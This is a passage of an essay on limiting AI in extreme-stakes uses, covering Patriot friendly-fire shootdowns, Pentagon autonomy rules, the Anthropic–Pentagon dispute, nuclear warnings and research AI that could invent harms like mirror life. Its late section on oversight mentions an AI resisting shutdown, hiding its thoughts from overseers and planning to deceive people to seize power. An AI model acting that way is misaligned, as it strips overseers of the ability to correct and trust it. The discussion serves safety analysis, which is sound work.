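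When a system must be extremely reliable, experiments can't justify the assumption that failures are independent, as Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. By the 3/n rule, a company that wanted to show directly that three checkers together miss only one harmful case in a million would need to test them on three million realistic harmful cases, with none getting past all three. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that some errors will get past every AI checker, and to design in a limit or a brake that still works when they do.

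## Military systems, where deployment is hard to refuse

The strictest way to limit an AI system is not to use it. Shah and colleagues recommend this for extreme-stakes settings, but they also expect military competition to push AI into some of them. A ban would therefore need someone able to impose it on the people who most want the technology. A supplier could refuse to sell, an armed force could restrict itself, a legislature could pass a law, or rival governments could reach an agreement, and Americans have tried a version of each.

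### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Computers had a large part in decisions to fire long before language models existed. The Patriot is an American missile-defence system whose radar tracks objects in the air. Its computer classifies each object and shows it to the crew as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends coded signals that friendly aircraft answer automatically, which is called identification friend or foe (IFF). In one mode the crew must order each shot, and in another the system fires by itself unless the crew stops it.

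On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the plane. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

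The first crew had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They could look at the icon, which showed a missile, and check for an IFF reply, but none came. Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report* noted that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

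A British inquiry also found that the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be friendly. The classification rules apparently made no use of that fact. DeepMind imagines its power-grid agent making the same kind of mistake because it lacks information that people elsewhere have.

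The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements with enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war. At those numbers, a classifier that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same four errors would have been about half a percent of the alarms. The crews had trained for heavy missile attacks like that. The Board found that their procedures were largely automatic and that they had learned to trust the software, which made sense for such attacks but suited Iraq poorly.

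Ordinary testing had already revealed one of the main faults, because IFF had performed badly in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Its recommendations required no new science. It proposed repairing IFF, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and connecting air-defence systems so that a battery would no longer rely on its own radar alone. It also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

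Adding human control is harder than it looks. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first rules on autonomous weapons, describes the Hornet case in *Army of None* (2018). The crew's system was in automatic mode, but the launchers were on standby and couldn't fire. When a ballistic-missile track appeared, headquarters ordered the crew to ready the launchers, intending only to prepare, but the system fired once they were ready.

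Three deaths are far below the threshold for severe harm. The Board even judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The American armed forces limit their own autonomous weapons, mainly through the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive replaced a 2012 version and aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It doesn't ban such weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves every shot.

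Most autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before they enter service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon also has to test hardware and software, train operators and commanders in what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions, and give them an interface that trained people readily understand. If a system's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, testers have to evaluate it again.

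These rules cover much of what went wrong with the Patriot, and they are stricter than any safeguard between the PocketOS agent and its database, but they have gaps. The senior review doesn't apply to human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode does much the same job. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are, and Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any autonomous weapon had been through the process.

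A directive also lasts only as long as the administration supports it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. These reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, but they could also loosen them, because the memorandum's stated aim, quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and war.

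A law would be harder to undo than the directive. That same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would legally require appropriate human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft takes the phrase from the directive, so it would write the existing standard into law without making "appropriate" any more precise.

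### A supplier that refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept a contract term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the negotiations.

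The weapons restriction was mostly about mistakes, whereas the surveillance restriction was mostly about democratic values. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote as Anthropic's chief executive that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He defended partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability research. Amodei gave no error rates, so his statement is a developer's informed judgement about its own product and can't replace a test result.

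Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel essential production, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

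Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A letter confirmed the designation the following week.

So the refusal kept one company's model out of some uses, but the customer could still buy another model. The restriction was also weak as safety engineering, because it relied on the customer to comply instead of blocking prohibited actions the way a shield does. It existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the military used Claude.

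### The government's case

According to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier setting limits beyond the law. On this view, elected leaders and military commanders are responsible for how the country fights, the directive already requires testing, and a company that sells a component shouldn't add a second set of rules that soldiers have to interpret in battle.

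Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time when it needed an exception to a restriction. If that was the proposal, it would have been useless to a crew with 60 seconds to decide. Michael also said that an executive's questions about Claude's role in a military operation made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

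Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He says the military faces too much operational uncertainty if a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. This is also a safety argument, because a system that stops halfway through a missile attack can get people killed, just as one that picks the wrong target can.

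Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws.

| | Federal district court, California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | A procurement statute about sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 supply-chain law about manipulation by "any person" |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model | It shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions |
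| Government's motive | To punish criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | To remove a supplier that refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the first case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that motive didn't matter under the broader law. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and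 being labelled a threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

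Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. The government's concession about black boxes makes that question more pressing, because Claude's replacement would have any technical weakness that Claude shares with its competitors. If the September ruling stands, a supplier that doubts its own product has a strong commercial reason to leave that doubt out of a contract.

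The pressure to deploy has grown. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that on 30 September Hegseth had announced a new command for drone operations. The command's organisers received near-term deadlines two months later, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Are current models fit for such uses?

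Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now studies automation at George Mason University, has argued for years that they aren't. Her 2017 paper for the British think tank Chatham House, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, sorts tasks by the kind of reasoning they need. Machines do well at skills such as holding an aircraft level, and at following rules when their sensors are good. As uncertainty grows, a task depends more on knowledge and expert judgement, where she thinks machines are much weaker. Deciding whether a dot on a radar screen is hostile can go from following a rule to needing judgement within seconds, as it did over Kuwait. In a 2025 paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, she called for a ban on generative AI in the control of any weapon, because language models make too many errors where lives are at stake.

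*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West, argues that AI companies have replaced the demanding risk thresholds of nuclear and defence engineering with vaguer ones of their own, and that talk of an arms race is used to justify the lower standards. This is an argument for safety engineering, since Khlaaf's complaint is that nobody has made these models meet its requirements.

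*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that putting commercial foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) into military systems gives attackers more ways in, and that armed forces may need to insulate their AI from such models. Most of the paper is about hostile actors and personal data, so it bears more on misuse than on mistakes. But it also undermines the DeepMind argument's premise that nobody is searching for the system's weaknesses, which is supposed to make mistakes easier to handle. In war an enemy is always searching for them, and can deliberately cause a weapon to make a mistake by sending up decoys or faking a signal.

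The best reply is that people do badly at these tasks too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress reported it was descending towards them. A system that acted on its own data might not have fired. Automation can also save lives in a narrow role. Since 2014 American F-16 fighters have carried software that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out.

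This reply is strong where engineers can define the task and test it thousands of times. The F-16 software needs only terrain, speed and height, and it acts only when a crash is otherwise nearly certain. Cummings's own scheme would assign that job to the machine. The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose model that has to decide who is a combatant, because there is no agreed list of situations to test it on. For that use, the reply amounts to a demand for evidence, which Amodei and Khlaaf also make.

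### Why human approval may not be enough

A common compromise is to let AI find or recommend targets and require a person to approve each one. The Tornado case shows how this can fail. A person made the final decision, but everything that person could see supported the computer's error.

A fast system may not leave a reviewer enough time to check its proposals. Suppose a defensive system proposes a target every ten seconds and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking every target takes 12 reviewers. If only one is on duty, commanders must either approve 11 of every 12 targets unchecked or hold fire while real missiles arrive. Commanders under attack will usually approve the unchecked targets.

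More time helps only if the reviewer also has information that the system didn't use. The other obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Cummings described this bias in a 2004 paper and noted that time pressure can make it worse. Training can counter it, but the Patriot crews' training had reinforced it.

Human approval still has some value, especially when the decision is slow and the reviewer can consult a separate sensor. A planner choosing a fixed target for the next day may have hours to review it. A missile-defence crew has about a minute or two, so most of the safety has to come from the system's design and the rules set before the attack.

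### Control of nuclear weapons

The harms in the military record so far are well below severe, but a nuclear war started by mistake would exceed any reasonable threshold. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shah and colleagues cite this agreement as an example of keeping AI out. It is a sentence in the White House's account of a meeting in Lima, not a treaty, and neither country has a way to check the other's compliance.

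The sentence covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the warning systems a president would rely on to know whether an attack had begun. A president might have only ten minutes or so to act on those warnings. American policy is broader on paper. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. But an analyst who reads an AI's summary of satellite data also counts as in the loop, and is in much the same position as the Tornado crew.

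In past false alarms, people have caught errors made by warning systems. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the computers of the American air-defence command, which displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed far too few for a real attack.

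DeepMind could count both incidents as successes, since people caught the errors and nobody launched a missile. But they give less reassurance that ordinary practice makes severe harm extremely unlikely. The American officers could check separate sensors, which is sound engineering. Petrov was largely guessing, and another officer might have passed the warning on. An AI that merged all the sensors into one confident assessment could remove the kind of independent evidence that showed the 1979 alarm was false. Keeping some raw sensor data outside the AI, and showing it to people trained to be skeptical, would preserve that check at little cost.

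## Research systems that could invent something harmful unawares

DeepMind's other exception is scientific research. Everyone who handles nuclear weapons knows what they can do, but an AI system doing research might design a material, an organism or a program that does what its users asked for and also causes terrible harm that neither they nor the system foresaw.

Shah and colleagues give two illustrations, ice-nine and mirror life. In a Vonnegut novel, a Marine general wants to free his troops from mud, and a physicist works out that ice-nine, a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature, would do this by freezing the water in the mud. But any water it freezes becomes more ice-nine, so it also freezes the oceans.

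Many of life's molecules can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism, which does not exist yet, would use the opposite forms. Some scientists warn that mirror bacteria could threaten the whole world because they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, 2026). If those scientists are right, the harm would be severe on any reading of DeepMind's threshold.

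Ice-nine and mirror bacteria would both spread on their own, so a single bad design could become a disaster for humanity. Most inventions are more like a new glue, which people can stop making if it turns out to be poisonous, so the exception probably covers only a small part of research.

### Why tests, shields and stages fit badly

In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant and blew out a candle with it, to show that it would not poison people or catch fire, as the gases then used in refrigerators could. The refrigerant was a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, a danger nobody in 1930 had any reason to test for.

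Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The case supports both sides of the debate, because sensible tests missed a danger to the whole planet, but the harm built up slowly enough for people to find that CFCs were the cause and stop using them. (DeepMind would probably class harm that slow as a structural risk.) If a harmful product spread by itself, people might not have decades to respond.

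A shield like the drug list in Utah's acne pilot would not work here, because a research system limited to things already known to be safe could never discover anything. A list of known dangers would not stop it from discovering new ones. A better rule might forbid a whole property, such as a product's ability to copy itself. That rule would cover ice-nine and mirror bacteria even if nobody had thought of either. It would not cover CFCs, though, and somebody would still have to recognise from the design that the product could spread.

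Staged deployment usually limits harm by starting small, but that would hardly help with something like the fictional ice-nine, because one crystal in the sea would be enough to freeze it. Harmless earlier designs may also give no warning that a later one is dangerous.

### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

Before testing the first atomic bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, calling this "the ultimate catastrophe".

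They ruled it out by comparing two rates. Hot air would gain energy from fusion and lose energy by radiating it away, so the reaction could sustain itself only if

energy gained from fusion > energy lost to radiation

Three of the project's scientists made the argument in a 1946 report. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Still, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures.

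This is good safety engineering without a trial, so the method doesn't always depend on learning from small failures. But it worked because somebody had thought of the danger and the physics was fairly well understood. The report still left open the possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work. It also appeared a year after the first test. Edward Teller, who co-wrote it, had written in 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test because the earlier calculations extrapolated further from known facts.

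Such calculations can be far off. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient was nearly inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Biologists have no equally simple comparison for mirror bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that they would evade immune systems is weak, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). He expects them to be much less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. Nobody can safely make one to find out. As a partial substitute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is among the organisations offering grants to study how immune systems respond to individual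 mirror molecules. Aviation engineers similarly test components when they can't measure the failure rate of the whole aircraft.

### Dangers that an AI never thinks about

If an AI understands something it designed better than its users do, they could try to learn about the danger from the AI. DeepMind's plan against misalignment, by Shah and colleagues, relies on a version of this called informed oversight. If people know everything the AI knew when it produced an output, and they correctly approve the output, then the output isn't misaligned. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this would not catch a side effect the AI didn't know about, citing the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022).

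Wentworth's example is the Hawaii chaff flower, which died out because people built things nearby without thinking about how to keep it alive. Someone reading the builders' minds would have found plans for the buildings and probably nothing about the flower. Wentworth guesses that more than 99 percent of the extinctions people cause are side effects like this one rather than deliberate. If a powerful AI changed the world on a similar scale, its overseers might likewise find no thought of harming people. They would have to predict the consequences of its plan themselves, and the plan would presumably be very complicated.

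His earlier post *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* applies the idea to an invention. A user asks a language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, and the user shares it online, after which nobody can take it back. The user never asked whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to mention the danger.

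The two examples need different remedies. In the generator case, the model has the answer, so a standard list of safety questions could elicit it. Under DeepMind's broad use of "know", the model might even count as having known. One reader of the post also objected that the real problem is everybody having access to a dangerous technology, which is closer to misuse. In the flower case, questions could not extract the answer because nobody had worked it out.

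A commenter called leogao made a similar distinction in reply to the 2022 post. The table adds DeepMind's categories to leogao's cases:

| How the AI comes to cause the harm | Could overseers find it in the AI's thoughts? | DeepMind's category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wants the harm, for example to avoid being shut down | Yes, unless it hides them | Misalignment |
| It foresees the harm as a side effect and doesn't care | Yes | Misalignment |
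| It could have foreseen the harm but never considered it | No | Mistake |
| It tried hard to foresee any harm and failed | No | Mistake |

Several of the other replies were about an AI that takes over the world. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought that an AI was much less likely to seize power by accident than by planning to deceive people. Rohin Shah, later first author on DeepMind's plan, argued that an AI on supervised computers would have to avoid the easiest plans for seizing power, because they would give it away. The risk of being noticed must therefore have influenced the AI at some point in its development, and overseers might detect that influence. Both arguments are plausible for a takeover, but they don't help when a system invents something harmful unknowingly, because a system that is trying to design a useful material has nothing to hide.

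Shlegeris also suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its proposal. Wentworth replied that organisations might never ask, that nobody knows how to train an AI to answer such a question from its own understanding of the world, and that people won't know which questions matter. Even Shlegeris's question leaves out effects that people never notice but would hate if they did.

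Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expected a superhuman AI to keep track of every important consequence of its actions, including the end of humanity. Wentworth replied, "Lazy data structures", referring to programs that compute a value only when it is needed. An AI may likewise be able to work out a consequence but never do so.

The most useful reply for research came from a commenter, William_S, who suggested rewarding an AI for criticisms that convince people they would be unhappy with a proposal. This would give the AI a reason to look for side effects. William_S also saw that an AI trained this way might find something alarming to say about every proposal, including the good ones, and people would learn to ignore it.

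### The people between a design and a disaster

A design for a new organism is only text until somebody makes the organism, which takes a laboratory, money, materials and usually some kind of approval. At each step a person may notice the danger. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that mirror life was not possible with current technology and would take large investments of time and money. These hurdles are the best argument for ordinary safeguards, since an AI's error here can't do damage in nine seconds, as one did at PocketOS.

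Mirror life is also evidence that people can foresee such dangers. In December 2024, 38 scientists (the count given in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published a warning in *Science*, with Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota as first author. They identified the danger by reasoning from existing knowledge, years before anyone could have made a mirror bacterium. They asked for a stop to work aimed at creating one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

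Scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus. Yet in 2019 the U.S. National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for research that sought to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped after studying the risks in detail. The ordinary funding process let the work through, and the danger became widely known largely because specialists, including some in the field, reconsidered. They had time to do so because the technology was still far off.

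Software has fewer of these human steps. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that was supposed to spread quietly across the internet. He had misjudged how often it should copy itself, and it clogged thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected at the time. Nobody had to fund or build anything between the design and the damage, though the damage was far below severe harm.

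### What institutions have done since the warning

Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who helped write the warning, said everyone needs to agree on how to proceed. AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, reported that the group was planning meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning, also asked the National Academies for a workshop. The proceedings, National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record a discussion, not agreed findings. Participants asked which existing or future tools could detect mirror molecules or cells.

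In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that more groups might eventually be able to try. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would not work, because the materials and skills exist around the world, and advises the United States to start by working with other scientific powers, especially China. Military rivals face a similar problem of having to trust each other's restraint, but a faster weapon gives a country an advantage, whereas escaped mirror bacteria could also harm the country that made them.

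Some scientists are pushing to ban or heavily restrict such research, as Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, but researchers disagree on where to draw the line. Mirror molecules may make good medicines, and some researchers want to build complex parts that a mirror cell would need, but for other purposes. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror molecules, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". His advice amounts to a safety margin, which means giving up some benefits.

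In July 2026, a global moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA were still proposals. No group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. Experts thought making one would take another 10 to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published in November, repeats that estimate.

A schedule of 10 to 30 years is comfortable at the present speed of research. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill that AI is more likely than not to lead to at least a century of technological progress within a decade. At ten times the present speed, those 10 to 30 years would shrink to one to three, and the two years that institutions have spent discussing mirror life would shrink to about ten weeks. Biology probably won't speed up that much, because growing cells and running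 experiments takes time, but work done entirely on computers might.

The number of inventions could also overwhelm reviewers. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. If a screening program flagged 1 percent of the stable crystals and a specialist studied each for a day, the review would take 3,800 working days, or about 15 years for one person, and nearly all the alarms would be false. Ordinary crystals don't need such careful review, since hardly any could cause severe harm, but organisms or self-copying software produced at the same rate would.

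In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe three ways people oversee AI agents in scientific settings: checking the work afterwards, watching it as it happens and steering it. They argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. None of these practices would by itself reveal a new kind of danger to a reviewer.

### More foresight or more inventions

DeepMind's first remedy for mistakes, a more capable AI, would increase both the number of inventions and the chance of spotting the dangerous ones. In a simple model, the expected number of harmful inventions that nobody catches is

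N × h × m

where N is the number of inventions, h is the share that are seriously harmful, and m is the share of those whose danger everyone misses. Suppose a better AI makes ten times as many inventions and cuts the misses from 20 percent to 5 percent. If h stays the same, the expected number of disasters still rises by a factor of 2.5. To keep the number from rising, the AI would have to cut the misses to 2 percent. More powerful technology might also raise h.

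There are reasons to expect AI to get better quickly at foreseeing harms. The 2024 warning about mirror life combined immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and an AI that had read all three literatures might have made the connection much earlier. Developers could also have a research system spend as much effort looking for harms as inventing.

Ramana Kumar, another commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post, gave a reason to expect the opposite. An AI can learn to make things that work because a sensor or a test run shows whether they do. Nobody has a comparable test for whether people will be happy with all the consequences. If that is right, ordinary training will improve invention faster than foresight, and developers will have to work on foresight separately. A second AI can help with this only if it doesn't miss the same consequences as the first.

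In the discussion of the fusion generator, one reader was more hopeful, because accident rates have generally fallen over the last few centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and AI could help them keep falling. The total risk depends heavily on how fast they fall. If the chance of a disastrous invention is 1 percent this year and halves every year, the total chance over all future years stays below 2 percent. If it stays at 1 percent a year, the total reaches about 63 percent within a century.
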